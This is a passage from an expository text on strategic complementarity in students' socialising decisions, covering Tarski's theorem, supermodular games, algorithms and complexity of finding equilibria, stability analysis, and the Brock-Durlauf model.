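Alfred Tarski's 1955 fixed-point theorem relies on order instead of continuity. An increasing map from a complete lattice into itself has a fixed point, where "increasing" means that a higher input gives an output at least as high. To apply this to students, call one outcome higher than another if no student socialises less in it and at least one socialises more. Some outcomes are not comparable, such as one where only Ana goes out and one where only Ben does. But the outcome where both go out is the lowest one above these two, and the outcome where neither does is the highest one below them. In a complete lattice, every collection of outcomes has such a lowest upper bound and highest lower bound. The set of all possible outcomes is a complete lattice if each student chooses between two actions, or chooses any amount of time from 0 to 1.

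Let B(x) be the outcome in which every student plays their lowest best response to x. With strategic complementarity, B never falls when x rises. The proof then takes four steps.

1. Collect every outcome x in which B(x) ≤ x, meaning that each student has a best response no higher than what that student is doing. All-party belongs to the collection, because nobody can do more.
2. Let x* be the highest outcome that is at or below everything in the collection.
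3. For any x in the collection, x* ≤ x, so B(x*) ≤ B(x) ≤ x. Thus B(x*) is also at or below everything in the collection. Since x* is the highest such outcome, B(x*) ≤ x*, and x* belongs to the collection itself.
4. Applying B to both sides gives B(B(x*)) ≤ B(x*), so B(x*) belongs to the collection too. It therefore cannot be below x*, and the two must be equal.

So x* is an equilibrium, and it is the lowest one because every equilibrium belongs to the collection. To find the greatest equilibrium, we reverse the argument, using the outcomes where nobody wants to do less and choosing the highest best response when there is a tie. Yu (2024), in *Generalization of Zhou fixed point theorem*, uses the same steps for maps with several best responses.

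In the continuous game with 0.05 ln S, the symmetric outcomes in the collection run from 0.1 to 0.5, together with 1. The lowest, 0.1, is indeed the least equilibrium.

Tarski's theorem guarantees that the two-action game has equilibria in which no student randomises. Each of the 101 students either studies or goes out, so the roughly 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible outcomes do not form a convex set. Best responses also jump at the tipping point, but the theorem still applies because they only jump upwards. The least and greatest equilibria are no-party and all-party. These were already obvious, but the same proof works if students value studying differently and care about different friends.

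The least equilibrium is also easy to find in such a class. Everyone starts at home. Those who want to go out do so, then those who want to join them, and so on. Nobody who has left home wants to return as the crowd grows, so the process stops after at most 101 rounds. Granovetter's riot spreads in this way, and the least equilibrium in his second crowd has a single rioter.

An upward jump in the best response can remove an equilibrium, but at least one always remains. With a taxi fare of 0.02, the continuous game keeps its equilibria at 0, 0.6 and 1. A fare of 0.2 removes the one at 0.6, because an evening out there is worth only 0.18, less than the fare. The best response then jumps from 0 to about 0.63 when M reaches about 0.62, passing from below the diagonal to above it without touching it. The no-party and all-party equilibria remain.

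If identical players each choose a single number and their best response has no downward jumps, there is an equilibrium in which they all choose the same number, even if the best response falls gradually in places. Vives and Vravosinos note that economists have rediscovered this argument many times, often for firms choosing how much to produce.

| Theorem | Possible outcomes | Best responses | What it guarantees |
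|---|---|---|---|
| Brouwer | compact and convex | one each, varying continuously | at least one equilibrium |
| Kakutani | compact and convex | convex sets, with limits of best responses included | at least one equilibrium |
| Tarski | complete lattice | never fall when others' choices rise | a least and a greatest equilibrium |

None of the three is the strongest in every case. Students who want solitude have best responses that decrease in their peers' choices, so Tarski's theorem does not apply, but Kakutani's guarantees an equilibrium if they can randomise.

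### Supermodular games

In a supermodular game, payoffs ensure that a player's best response never falls when other players raise their actions. For smooth payoffs, Vives and Vravosinos require that a player's marginal gain from raising one action does not fall when the player raises another of their own actions, or when anyone else raises theirs. Each student in the continuous game has only one action, so only the second condition matters. It holds with 101 students, because a one-unit increase in a classmate's socialising raises a student's marginal gain from socialising by 2/100, or 0.02.

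In *Party On* (2020), Lleras-Muney and colleagues use Brouwer's theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists, but their model can also be treated as a supermodular game, with more socialising and less study as the higher actions. When classmates socialise more, a student gains more from socialising, while the gain from studying less stays the same. Socialising more and studying less also reinforce each other, because a student who studies less has more leisure, so the leisure given up to see friends is less valuable. The model therefore has a least and a greatest equilibrium, with or without Inada conditions.

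Tarski's theorem can prove that an equilibrium exists even when players' tastes are private. *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (2024) applies it to a game with private information, and notes that it works equally well on the players' plans and on the probabilities with which they choose each action. Lleras-Muney and colleagues use a list of expected socialising times. The map from one such list to the next is increasing as well as continuous, so Tarski's theorem applies there too.

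The mathematician Donald Topkis first used Tarski's theorem in 1979 to show that supermodular games have a least and a greatest equilibrium, and gave two algorithms for finding an equilibrium. Xavier Vives brought the approach into economics in work published in 1985 and 1990, and began the study of how the whole set of equilibria is ordered. Vives and Vravosinos add that if identical players each choose a single number and complementarity is strict, they all make the same choice in every equilibrium. In the continuous game, this is because a student who goes out more than a classmate sees a slightly less sociable set of others than that classmate does, and so has no reason to go out more. A search for equilibria in either numerical game can therefore exclude outcomes in which students make different definite choices. The result does not carry over to friendship networks like those of Jackson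 and Zenou, where students with different friends are not interchangeable.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that the least and greatest equilibria also limit what players can rationally do, even if they do not expect an equilibrium. In the continuous game with 0.05 ln S, the best response to classmates who never socialise is about 0.074, and socialising less than that is worse whatever the others do. If students realise this about each other, each expects at least 0.074 from the rest and so chooses at least 0.092. Repeating the reasoning raises the minimum to 0.097, and so on up to 0.1. It rules out nothing between 0.1 and 1, a range that includes both stable equilibria.

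If the coefficient is 0.1 instead, there is only one equilibrium, and the same reasoning leads to it. The lower limit rises to 0.14, 0.19 and 0.23, slows down near 0.3, and reaches 1 in the eighteenth round. No student is likely to think through 18 rounds, but a class that adjusted each week to the previous week's choices would follow the same path and reach the equilibrium within a term or two.

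In 1994, Lin Zhou proved that the equilibria of a supermodular game form a complete lattice. This matters when students belong to different circles. Suppose that the drama club and the rowing club each go out only as a group, and that Chloe goes out only if both clubs do. One equilibrium has only the drama club out, and another has only the rowing club out. Combining them gives an outcome with both clubs out and Chloe at home, which is not an equilibrium because Chloe would join them. The lowest equilibrium above both equilibria has everyone out. Zhou's theorem guarantees that such a lowest equilibrium always exists. Yu proves this by looking only at outcomes at least as high as the combined one and finding the lowest equilibrium among them.

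### Weaker conditions

These results do not require complementarity everywhere. Supermodularity requires that the gain from a higher action never fall as others do more. In 1994, Milgrom and Chris Shannon replaced this with a condition on the sign of the gain. If a higher action is at least as good as a lower one when others do little, it must remain so when others do more, and if it is strictly better, it must remain strictly better. Suppose the bar in the two-action game becomes crowded, so that going out is worth 8 when m is 0.8 but only 7 when m is 1. The gain over studying falls from 2 to 1, so the game is no longer supermodular. But going out is still the better choice, so the best responses and equilibria do not change. If crowding cut the value of going out to 5, students would study instead and the result would fail.

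Two papers from 2024 weaken the assumptions further. *Nash equilibria of quasisupermodular games* proves existence for games of the kind Milgrom and Shannon studied without assuming continuity or compactness. Yu, in *Nash equilibria of games with generalized complementarities*, also drops the requirement that a strict preference stay strict as others' actions rise. A student who strictly prefers going out when few others do may then be indifferent when many do. Yu shows that players can still choose best responses that never fall when others' actions rise, so an equilibrium exists by Tarski's theorem.

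But there may be no least or greatest equilibrium. In one of Yu's examples, the first player gains from raising their action whenever the second player's action is above zero. The second player is indifferent among all actions strictly between 0 and 1, and prefers them to either endpoint. In every equilibrium the first player chooses the maximum and the second chooses any action strictly between 0 and 1, so no equilibrium is the lowest or highest. Yu gives somewhat stronger conditions under which the equilibria again form a complete lattice, and derives Zhou's theorem as a special case.

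In *Generalization of Zhou fixed point theorem*, Yu also allows the choices open to one player to depend on what others do, as when a guest cannot stay at a party longer than the host. Most of this generality is unnecessary for students who each choose only how much to go out, because the conditions on how a player's own actions fit together hold automatically when there is one action on a single scale. These conditions matter more in models where students choose several things at once.

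### Effort without an upper limit

All three theorems need an upper limit on what students can do. Without one, the set of possible outcomes is not compact, and it is not a complete lattice because it has no highest outcome. Time has a natural limit, but there may be no obvious limit on the money or energy students put into their social lives.

If the limit of 1 is removed from the original continuous game, the best response is 2M − 0.6 when M is above 0.3 and 0 otherwise. No-party and 0.6 remain equilibria, but all-party does not, because students whose classmates choose 1 now want to choose 1.4.

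The game has no equilibrium if the payoff also includes 0.1 ln S. Because the coefficient is above 0.09, a student's best response is always higher than the level the others choose. If classmates choose 0.3, the student wants about 0.32; if they choose 1, about 1.47; and if they choose 2, about 3.43. Each student has a definite best response to any given level, but no level is a best response to itself. This escalation stopped at all-party when the limit was in place, but now it has no upper bound.

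The Inada condition therefore contributes to the failure here by removing the no-party equilibrium, which would otherwise have survived. Economists who want to leave effort unbounded have to limit the strength of peer influence instead, as Antonio Cabrales, Antoni Calvó-Armengol and Yves Zenou do to obtain interior equilibria in their model of study and social effort.

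## Finding every equilibrium and testing its stability

In a game with complementarity, the least and greatest equilibria are the easiest to find. The search for the least starts with every student at the lowest possible choice, as in the class where everyone starts at home. All students then switch to their best responses, and this repeats until nobody changes. Choices can only rise along the way, but they cannot rise past any equilibrium, because students whose classmates do no more than in that equilibrium will do no more than in it themselves. The process therefore ends at the least equilibrium. The same process leads down to the greatest equilibrium if it starts from the highest possible choices. If several choices tie for best, students take the lowest on the way up and the highest on the way down.

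If both runs end in the same place, the game has only one equilibrium, because any other would have to lie between the two end points. This happens in the continuous game with 0.1 ln S, where both runs end at all-party. In the original continuous game, both corners are equilibria, so neither run moves, and the outcomes in between still have to be searched. Identical students make the same choice in every equilibrium of this game, so the only other equilibrium is the interior one at 0.6.

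Iteration alone would have missed the equilibrium at 0.6. A class that starts at 0.7 moves to 0.8 and then to 1, while a class that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0. The distance from 0.6 doubles each round until the class reaches the limit of 0 or 1.

### A course graded on a curve

The two runs have more work to do in a game that an economics professor set for his own students. Garivaltis (2021), in *Grade Inflation and Stunted Effort in a Curved Economics Course*, analyses the following rule. If the class average in an exam falls below a target m, every student receives the same number of free points, enough to bring the average up to m. A student's effort x, between 0 and 1, is also the exam mark before the curve, and the remaining 1 − x is leisure. The payoff is

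grade^α × leisure^(1 − α)

where α measures how much the student cares about the grade. Without a curve, the student would choose x = α.

Studying is the higher action here. When classmates study harder, the average rises and a student receives fewer free points. This lowers the student's grade, so the externality is negative. But a student with a lower grade gains more from each extra mark, so classmates' effort increases the student's incentive to study and efforts are complements.

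With two students, α = 0.75 and a target of 0.7, each student's best response to the other's effort y is 0.4 + 0.25y as long as y is below about 0.72. Above that level, the student does better to give up on the free points and choose 0.75. The run from the bottom goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.525, and settles at about 0.533. The run from the top drops from 1 to 0.75 and stays there. No equilibrium lies between these two, because the best response jumps from 0.58 to 0.75 when y is about 0.72 and so never equals y in that range.

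In the low equilibrium, both students score 53% and the curve raises their grades to 70%. In the high equilibrium, they score 75% and the curve adds nothing. Both prefer the low equilibrium, which gives each a payoff of 0.63, compared with 0.57 in the high one. The high equilibrium is fragile. If one student slips to 71% in one exam, the other responds with 58% in the next, and both scores then fall to the low equilibrium of 53.3%.

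Garivaltis gives formulas for every pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no student chooses at random. With n students there are n + 2 types. In one, nobody gets free points, and in another, the curve applies but everyone still studies. In the remaining n types, the k students who care least about grades do no work, with one type for each k from 1 to n. The types can be ranked by effort, and students are better off in those with less of it.

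In a very large class where the curve applies and everyone studies, each student's grade and leisure rise by the same factor, the target m divided by the average α. With a target of 0.8 and an average α of 0.7, the factor is about 1.14. A student with α = 0.9 then cuts effort from 0.9 to 0.886, while one with α = 0.6 cuts it from 0.6 to 0.543, so the curve widens the gap in what they learn.

### Two triangles of friends

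Students usually care more about what their friends do than about the class average, and this can create equilibria in which only part of the class goes out. Suppose A, B and C are all friends with one another, and so are D, E and F. The only other friendship is between C and D. Each student goes out if at least 60% of their friends do, so a student with two friends needs both to go, and a student with three needs at least two.

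No-party and all-party are equilibria. So is the outcome in which A, B and C go out while the others study:

| Student | Friends | Share of friends out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 100% | go out |
| B | A, C | 100% | go out |
| C | A, B, D | 67% | go out |
| D | C, E, F | 33% | study |
| E | D, F | 0% | study |
| F | D, E | 0% | study |

The fourth equilibrium is the mirror image, with D, E and F out. There are no others, because all three members of a triangle must make the same choice. A and B each study only if both of their friends do, and C studies only if at least one of A and B does, so if any of the three goes out, they all do.

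These students have identical preferences, but the two triangles can keep behaving differently because enough of each student's friendships stay inside their own triangle. Stephen Morris used this idea of cohesion in his 2000 article *Contagion* to work out how far a new behaviour can spread through a network. A group is q-cohesive if every member has at least a share q of their friends inside it. The partying triangle is 0.6-cohesive, since C, the member with the smallest share, has 67% of friends in it. In the studying triangle, each member has more than 40% of friends at home. A set of students going out is an equilibrium exactly when everyone in the set has at least 60% of their friends going out and everyone else has more than 40% of their friends at home.

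The split would survive any threshold above a third and up to two thirds. At 30%, D would start partying because C does, and eventually everyone would party. At 70%, C would party only if D did too, so neither triangle could party without the other. Extra friendships between the triangles can also end the split. If every student had two friends in the other triangle, only half of each student's friends would be in their own, and one triangle could not keep partying alone.

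*Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) extends this analysis to students with different thresholds. It divides the strength of each student's friendships by that student's threshold, so that each student goes out if their friendships with others who go out total at least 1. Students who would go out alone need a separate adjustment. The method then deletes everyone whose friendships with the remaining students total less than 1, and repeats until no one else is deleted. This is another form of the run from the top, and the students left are those who go out in the greatest equilibrium. Reversing the roles of going out and staying in gives the least equilibrium. The paper also describes the equilibria in between exactly, but gives no quick way to find them, because that means checking many possible groups.

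### Echenique's search

With six students there are only 64 outcomes, and a computer can check each one. A class of 101 has far too many. Echenique (2007), in *Finding all equilibria in games of strategic complements*, presented the first method for finding every pure equilibrium that improves on such a check. It uses the run from the bottom again and again, as *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) also describes:

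1. Find the least and greatest equilibria.
2. Starting from the least, pick one student and require that student to do more than before. Let the others respond upwards until they settle. Record the result as a candidate, and do the same for each student in turn.
3. Repeat step 2 from every new candidate, until the only outcomes left to explore are ones already on the list.
4. Keep the candidates in which no student would rather return to a lower action that the search had ruled out.

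This search finds every equilibrium. In any equilibrium above a given candidate, at least one student does more than in the candidate. When the search requires that student to do more and the others respond, no one ends up doing more than in that equilibrium. The search therefore moves up towards the equilibrium and must eventually reach it.

In the two triangles, the search starts with everyone at home and sends A out. Nobody follows, because only half of B's friends and a third of C's are out. "A alone" fails the final check, because A would rather go home, but the search can continue from it. Sending B out as well means that two of C's three friends are out, so C joins them, which gives the first split equilibrium. Sending E out next brings in D, whose friends C and E are now both out, and then F, which gives the all-party equilibrium. Starting with D, E or F finds the other split.

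The method saves a lot of work when there are few equilibria, but no method can list them all quickly when there are very many. Suppose a year group of 99 students consists of 33 such triangles, with one friendship linking each triangle to the next in a ring. The students in each triangle can all party or all study, regardless of what the other triangles do, so the game has 2³³ equilibria, about 8.6 billion.

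### How hard it is to find one equilibrium

Even a single equilibrium can take a long time to find. Computer scientists have shown that finding a pure equilibrium of a supermodular game is as hard as finding a fixed point of an increasing map on a grid, where Tarski's theorem guarantees that one exists. They measure difficulty by the number of queries, each of which reveals everybody's best response to one outcome.

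If each of k students has only two actions, iteration from the bottom takes at most k rounds. According to *Quantum Query Complexity of Finding a Tarski Fixed Point* (2026), no method can do much better, because the number of queries must grow in proportion to k. With n levels of action, iteration may need about n × k queries. For 101 students who divide 16 waking hours to the nearest minute, this is at most about 97,000, which a computer can handle easily. But measuring time to the thousandth of a minute could multiply the number of rounds by a thousand. If there were a single number to find, a search that halved the range each time would need only about ten more steps.

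Until 2026, nobody knew how well such halving could work with many players. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, largely settled the question. They proved that for three or more players the number of queries needed is at most of the order of

5^k × (log n)^(log k)

with logarithms to base two and the exponent rounded up. They also proved a lower bound in which log n has half that exponent. No method can therefore keep the number of queries within a fixed power of k and log n. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds*, reached a related result for methods that do not use randomness. The requirement grows as (log n)² with two, three or four players, but at least as (log n)³ with nine, and no single exponent is enough for every number of players.

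A method that uses the payoff formulas directly, instead of only querying best responses, is unlikely to avoid these limits. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) showed in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* that if any one of several assumptions used in cryptography holds, the computing time must grow faster than any fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

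These results describe the worst case and matter little for a class. With 101 students, the factor 5^k has 71 digits, so plain iteration is far better than the new method. The results do cast doubt on the claim that people will reach an equilibrium because one exists. In some large games with finely divided choices, even a computer given every payoff could not find one in a reasonable time.

### Slopes and response matrices

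An equilibrium is locally stable if a group that starts close enough to it returns to it. For identical students, stability depends on the slope of the best response. After a small change in classmates' average, the disturbance shrinks from round to round if a student's response changes by less than the average did, and grows if it changes by more.

In the continuous game, the best response has slope 2 at the interior equilibrium, which is therefore unstable, and slope zero at both corners, which are stable. For example, if the whole class goes out for 0.2 of its time one week, the best response is still 0, so everyone stays home the next week. Adding 0.05 ln S to the payoff makes the slope about 0.33 at the equilibrium where S is 0.1 and about 1.67 at the one where S is 0.5. A small disturbance therefore shrinks by two thirds each round at the first equilibrium and grows by two thirds at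 the second.

A single slope is not enough when there are several types of student. Suppose that a rise of one percentage point in the share of first-years who go out raises the first-years' own response by 0.5 points and the second-years' by 0.7. A rise among second-years has the matching effects, 0.5 on themselves and 0.7 on first-years. Economists put these numbers in a response matrix, with one row for each type that responds and one column for each type that influences it:

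| | Influence of first-years | Influence of second-years |
|---|---|---|
| First-years respond by | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Second-years respond by | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A disturbance can grow even though no entry in the matrix exceeds 1. If both shares rise by one point together, each year's share then rises by 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 points, and the disturbance grows. If one share rises by a point while the other falls by a point, each then moves only 0.2 points in the opposite direction, and the disturbance dies out. The matrix's eigenvalues are therefore 1.2 and −0.2. An equilibrium is stable if the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, is below 1, and unstable if it is above 1. Here it is 1.2, so this equilibrium is unstable.

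The test also works when each student's choice is tracked separately. In the continuous game with 101 students, each responds to each classmate with a slope of 2/100. The spectral radius at the interior equilibrium is 2, which is the eigenvalue for equal changes by all students. If one student goes out for 0.1 more than the equilibrium amount and another for 0.1 less, their next choices are within 0.002 of that amount. A disturbance moves the class away from the equilibrium only if it changes the average, as almost any real disturbance would.

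### Counting stable and unstable equilibria

*Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (Volpe, 2026) applies this test to a model with several types of people choosing between two actions. Tastes are private, and each person responds to the expected share of each type that takes a given action. A type's row in the response matrix is large if others influence it strongly or if many of its members are close to indifferent. If influence runs in only one direction, say from third-years to second-years to first-years and not within a year, the spectral radius is zero, so the equilibrium is unique and stable however strong the influence.

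Volpe proves that, for almost all distributions of tastes, the number of equilibria is finite and odd, and the number of unstable equilibria is at least the number of stable ones minus one. With a single type and positive influence, this can be seen by graphing the response curve. The curve starts above the diagonal because some people would go out even if no one else did, and ends below it because some would stay in whatever others did. It must therefore cross the diagonal an odd number of times. It crosses downward at stable equilibria and upward at unstable ones, so the two alternate.

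"Almost all" excludes cases where the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it, as it does in the continuous game when the coefficient of ln S is exactly 0.09. Volpe's theorem doesn't apply to the count of four equilibria in the two triangles, because that count covers only definite choices by students with identical, known tastes.

With more types, there can be many more unstable equilibria than the minimum. Suppose two year groups do not influence each other, and each has a low equilibrium, a tipping point and a high equilibrium. Together they have nine equilibria. Four are stable, with each year at its low or high level. The other five are unstable because at least one year is at its tipping point.

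Complementarity alone does not guarantee a stable equilibrium. *On the Existence of Stable Equilibria in Monotone Games* proves that one exists under very general conditions, but gives examples in which none does. In a simple case, students want only to match the class average. Every common amount of socialising is then an equilibrium, but none is stable, because after a disturbance the class stays at its new average instead of returning to the old one.

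Echenique and Edlin (2004) prove in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements* that when complementarity is strict, every equilibrium in which students choose at random, such as the one at 0.6 in the two-action game, is unstable under a broad class of learning rules. A search for stable outcomes can therefore ignore these equilibria. Echenique (2003) shows in *Mixed equilibria in games of strategic complementarities* that if each player's actions lie on a single scale, the least and greatest equilibria are pure even when players can randomise.

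### When some students want to be different

Volpe also allows negative influence, where people move away from what others do. This can leave a group with a single equilibrium that is unstable. Suppose first-years copy second-years, but second-years do the opposite of first-years. If more second-years study, more first-years will too, which leads second-years to study less, and then first-years also study less. When both reactions are strong, these swings get larger.

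Other negative influences do not harm stability. Suppose the rowing club and the drama club avoid each other. More rowers at the bar means fewer actors, and fewer actors means more rowers, so each club's behaviour still reinforces itself. Volpe shows that as long as chains of influence do not, on balance, turn a type against its own behaviour, the usual pattern holds and there are several stable equilibria whenever there is an unstable one.

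But the clubs may disagree about which equilibrium is better. When two types avoid each other in this way, the equilibrium with the most rowers out also has the fewest actors out. If both clubs would otherwise like to go out, each prefers the equilibrium in which its own members are at the bar. Neither equilibrium is better for everybody, so neither is a coordination failure.

Reversing the order of one club's actions turns the two clubs' game into a game of complements, as with the roommates and their textbook. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, determines when this reversal works on a network of people who choose between two actions and all want to differ from their neighbours. It works exactly when the people can be split into two groups with links only between the groups. When it does, Neary suggests, Echenique's search could find all the equilibria. On any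 other network, some games of this sort have no pure equilibrium, such as when three students in a ring each want to do the opposite of the one before.

Volpe applies the model to Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee that randomly assigned primary-school children to classrooms, and finds differences between types. Boys and girls conform much more to classmates of their own gender, which a model with one average for the whole class would not capture.

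### Temporary shocks with lasting effects

Stability is local, so a large enough disturbance can move a class from one stable equilibrium to another. Suppose students in the continuous game respond each week to the previous week's average, and everyone is out all the time. Exams then raise the advantage of study from 0.6 to 1.3, which changes the best response from 2M − 0.6 to 2M − 1.3 until the exams end.

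| Week | Average if exams last one week | Average if exams last two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| before exams | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

If exams last one week, the average is still above the tipping point of 0.6 when they end, and the parties resume. If they last two weeks, the average falls below 0.6 and the parties never resume, even though every payoff has returned to its original value. If the advantage of study during exams is no more than 1, the exams have no effect however long they last, because students whose classmates are all out stay out too.

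Getting the class to go out again takes another push. A subsidy has no effect unless it makes the first moment alone at the bar more attractive than studying, because nobody wants to be the first to go. If free drinks turned study's advantage of 0.6 into a disadvantage of 0.3, the average would rise to 0.3 in the first week and 0.9 in the second. If the offer ended after one week, everyone would go back to studying, but if it ended after two, the parties would continue.

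On a network, the effect of a shock depends on where it falls. Langtry and colleagues give an example in which halving the strength of one friendship changes nobody's behaviour in the greatest equilibrium, but a further cut of 2% makes three people stop. When actions are all-or-nothing, a shock either stops completely or passes on at full strength, rather than fading with distance.

The order in which students react can also matter. Suppose everyone in the two triangles is going out when A misses a week through illness. If A reacts first afterwards, A sees B and C out and rejoins them. If B reacts first, B has only C for company and stays in. A then has no reason to return, and C, left with only D, stays in too. D, E and F keep going out. If everyone reacts at once each week, A and B take turns staying in forever, because each is put off by the other's absence the week before.

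Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, shows how to find the lowest and highest equilibria that the group can reach after such a disturbance. To find the lowest, only students who want to go home switch at first, until no more want to, and then only those who want to go out. Reversing the order gives the highest. After A's illness, the lowest is the party of D, E and F, and the highest is all-party. The class can no longer end up with everyone at home, whatever order students react in.

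Neary proves that this range can only shrink as people respond, so an outcome once ruled out never becomes possible again. A single decision may leave only one equilibrium within reach. In Neary's example, six players on a different network also have a threshold of 60% and four equilibria. From one starting point, they can reach three of the four, including the lowest and the highest. If one particular player at the edge of the network joins in first, they can reach only the equilibrium where everybody joins in.

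## How strong peer influence must be for several equilibria

Cooper and John showed that several symmetric equilibria can exist only if the best response rises at least one for one with peers' choices somewhere, so complementarity alone is not enough. To see why, we can write the payoff in the continuous game with letters in place of numbers, as −cS − S²/2 + bSM, where c is the private advantage of study and b is the strength of peer influence. The best response is then bM − c, cut off at 0 and 1. The original game has b = 2 and c = 0.6.

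Suppose there are two equilibria, one where everyone spends 0.2 of their time socialising and one where everyone spends 0.7. Between them the average rises by 0.5, and the best response must also rise by 0.5. If b is below 1, the best response always rises by less than the average, so there is only one equilibrium.

A steep response alone does not guarantee several equilibria. With c = 0.6 and b = 1.3, the share of students going out falls from 1 to 0.7, then 0.31, then 0, and no-party is the only equilibrium. All-party is an equilibrium only if b − c is at least 1, so with c = 0.6, b must be at least 1.6. No-party is an equilibrium only if c is at least 0, since otherwise some students would go out even if nobody else did. The game therefore has both equilibria only if c lies between 0 and b − 1. Studying must be attractive enough to keep students at home when nobody else goes out, but not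 so attractive that some stay home when everyone else goes out. When b is 2, this range runs from 0 to 1, and when b is 1.2, only from 0 to 0.2.

### Moderate social influence

Real students have different friends and respond to them differently. In 2000, the economists Edward Glaeser and José Scheinkman proposed a general condition for such groups, which they called moderate social influence. A change in peers' average action must affect a student's marginal payoff less than an equal change in the student's own action does. *Stationary Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games with Weakly Interacting Players* (Horst, 2004) gives a version in which each player may influence every other player differently. For each player, the others' effects on marginal payoff must add up to less than the effect of the player's own action, by some fixed margin. In the continuous game, the own effect is 1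 and the others' combined effect is b, so the condition is again that b is below 1.

The condition guarantees at most one equilibrium because it makes best responses shrink the gap between any two outcomes. Suppose the student whose choice differs most between two outcomes differs by 0.4. No student's peer average can then differ by more than 0.4, because an average cannot change by more than the part of it that changes most. If no best response has a slope above 0.5, the responses to the two outcomes differ by at most 0.2, the responses to those by at most 0.1, and so on. A map that shrinks every gap in this way is called a contraction. If there were two different equilibria, best responses would leave both unchanged, so the gap between them could not shrink.

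The same argument shows that a class will approach the equilibrium from any starting point if students respond each week to what their classmates did the week before. With a slope of 0.5, if one class starts with nobody partying and another with everybody partying, the shares of students who party differ by less than 0.001 after ten weeks.

Nothing in the argument depends on who is friends with whom, or on whether influence is positive. Suppose two cliques each want to differ from the other, and a student who goes out for a share a of the time gets

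ln a + ln(1 − a) + (λ/2)(a − A)²

where A is the other clique's average and λ is the strength of the wish to differ. Where both cliques go out half the time, the own effect is 8 − λ and the other clique's effect is λ in size. The second is smaller as long as λ is below 4, and in that case going out half the time is the only equilibrium. At λ = 4.04 there are already two more, in which one clique goes out 55% of the time and the other 45%.

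Horst and Scheinkman's *Equilibria in systems of social interactions* (2006) proves that a unique equilibrium exists for infinitely many people who respond both to particular neighbours and to the population as a whole. The uniqueness result requires the two kinds of influence together to be moderate. Their *A limit theorem for systems of social interactions* (2009) shows that the equilibria of large finite groups converge to the single equilibrium of an infinite group. This result also requires the pattern of influence to look the same from everyone's position.

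A group with a leader does not meet that last requirement. Suppose one popular student ignores everyone else, and each of the others socialises 0.8 hours more for every extra hour the leader does. There is a single equilibrium for any given tastes, but the leader affects each student's hours as much in a year group of 10,000 as in one of 100. Two year groups can therefore behave very differently because of one person's tastes. Horst notes that moderate influence rules out herding in which everybody copies a leader, but it allows partial copying like this.

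Strong peer influence can also produce large differences between classes without a second equilibrium. Suppose the best response has a slope of 0.9 and the private advantage of study falls by 0.05. Each student at first socialises 0.05 more, then responds to the others' increases by adding 0.045, then 0.0405, and so on, for a total of 0.5 if nobody reaches a limit. The ratio of this total to the response without peer influence is the social multiplier, 1/(1 − slope), which is 10 here and would be 2 with a slope of 0.5. Two classes with almost identical tastes could therefore appear to be at different equilibria even though each has only one.

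A game can fail the condition and still have only one equilibrium. This happens in the game with b = 1.3 and in a school where strong influence runs only from older years to younger ones.

### Brock and Durlauf's model

When students choose between two actions, an individual's best response jumps, so its slope tells us little. William Brock and Steven Durlauf, in a model published in 2001, gave each student a private random taste, which makes the response of the whole group smooth. Count going out as +1 and studying as −1, and let m now stand for the average choice that students expect. It runs from −1, if everyone studies, to 1, if everyone goes out, and the share going out is (1 + m)/2. A student who makes choice ω gets

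hω + Jmω + a random taste for that choice

where h is the private bias towards going out and J is the strength of peer influence. Before tastes, going out is therefore better than studying by 2h + 2Jm. The difference between a student's two random tastes follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve much like the normal one. Its standard deviation is about 1.81/β, so a higher β means that students are more alike. The share for whom going out is better is

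1/(1 + e^(−2β(h + Jm)))

In equilibrium, students' expectation is correct. Doubling this share and subtracting 1 turns it back into an average choice, which gives the equation

m = tanh(βh + βJm)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Its slope is 1 at zero and lower everywhere else, so the slope of the right-hand side never exceeds βJ. There is one equilibrium if βJ is at most 1, and there are three if βJ is above 1 and h is zero.

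With βJ = 1.5 and h = 0, the stable equilibria are m = 0.86 and m = −0.86, so about 93% of students go out in one and 7% in the other. The third equilibrium, m = 0, where half go out, is a tipping point because the slope there is 1.5, which is above 1. The average student has no private preference between the two actions, yet in either stable equilibrium nearly all students choose the same one.

A private bias makes the equilibria unequal and, if it is strong enough, removes one. When βh is 0.1, 10% of students go out in the low equilibrium and 95% in the high one, and the tipping point is at 40%. A stronger bias brings the low equilibrium and the tipping point closer together until they meet. The slope of the right-hand side is exactly 1 there, so 1.5(1 − m²) = 1 and m is −0.577. Substituting this into the equation gives βh = 0.21. Just below this limit, the low equilibrium is still possible,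 with about 21% of students going out, but just above it the only equilibrium has about 96% going out. A bias towards studying has the mirror-image effect.

The limit on the bias rises with the strength of influence, from 0.06 when βJ is 1.2 to 0.53 when βJ is 2.

### Why varied tastes can leave one equilibrium

The two-action game fits into this model. Going out is worth 10 times the share who go out, and studying is worth 6. The gain from going out is therefore 5m − 1, so J = 2.5 and h = −0.5. In the original game, all students had the same tastes. The table shows what happens if they differ in how much they like going out compared with studying.

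| Standard deviation of tastes | Low equilibrium | Tipping point | High equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | almost 0% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 69% | 96% |
| 2.5 | 1.4% | 76% | 89% |
| 3 | 3% | none | none |

The high equilibrium disappears when the standard deviation reaches about 2.6. The average student and the value of company are the same in every row.

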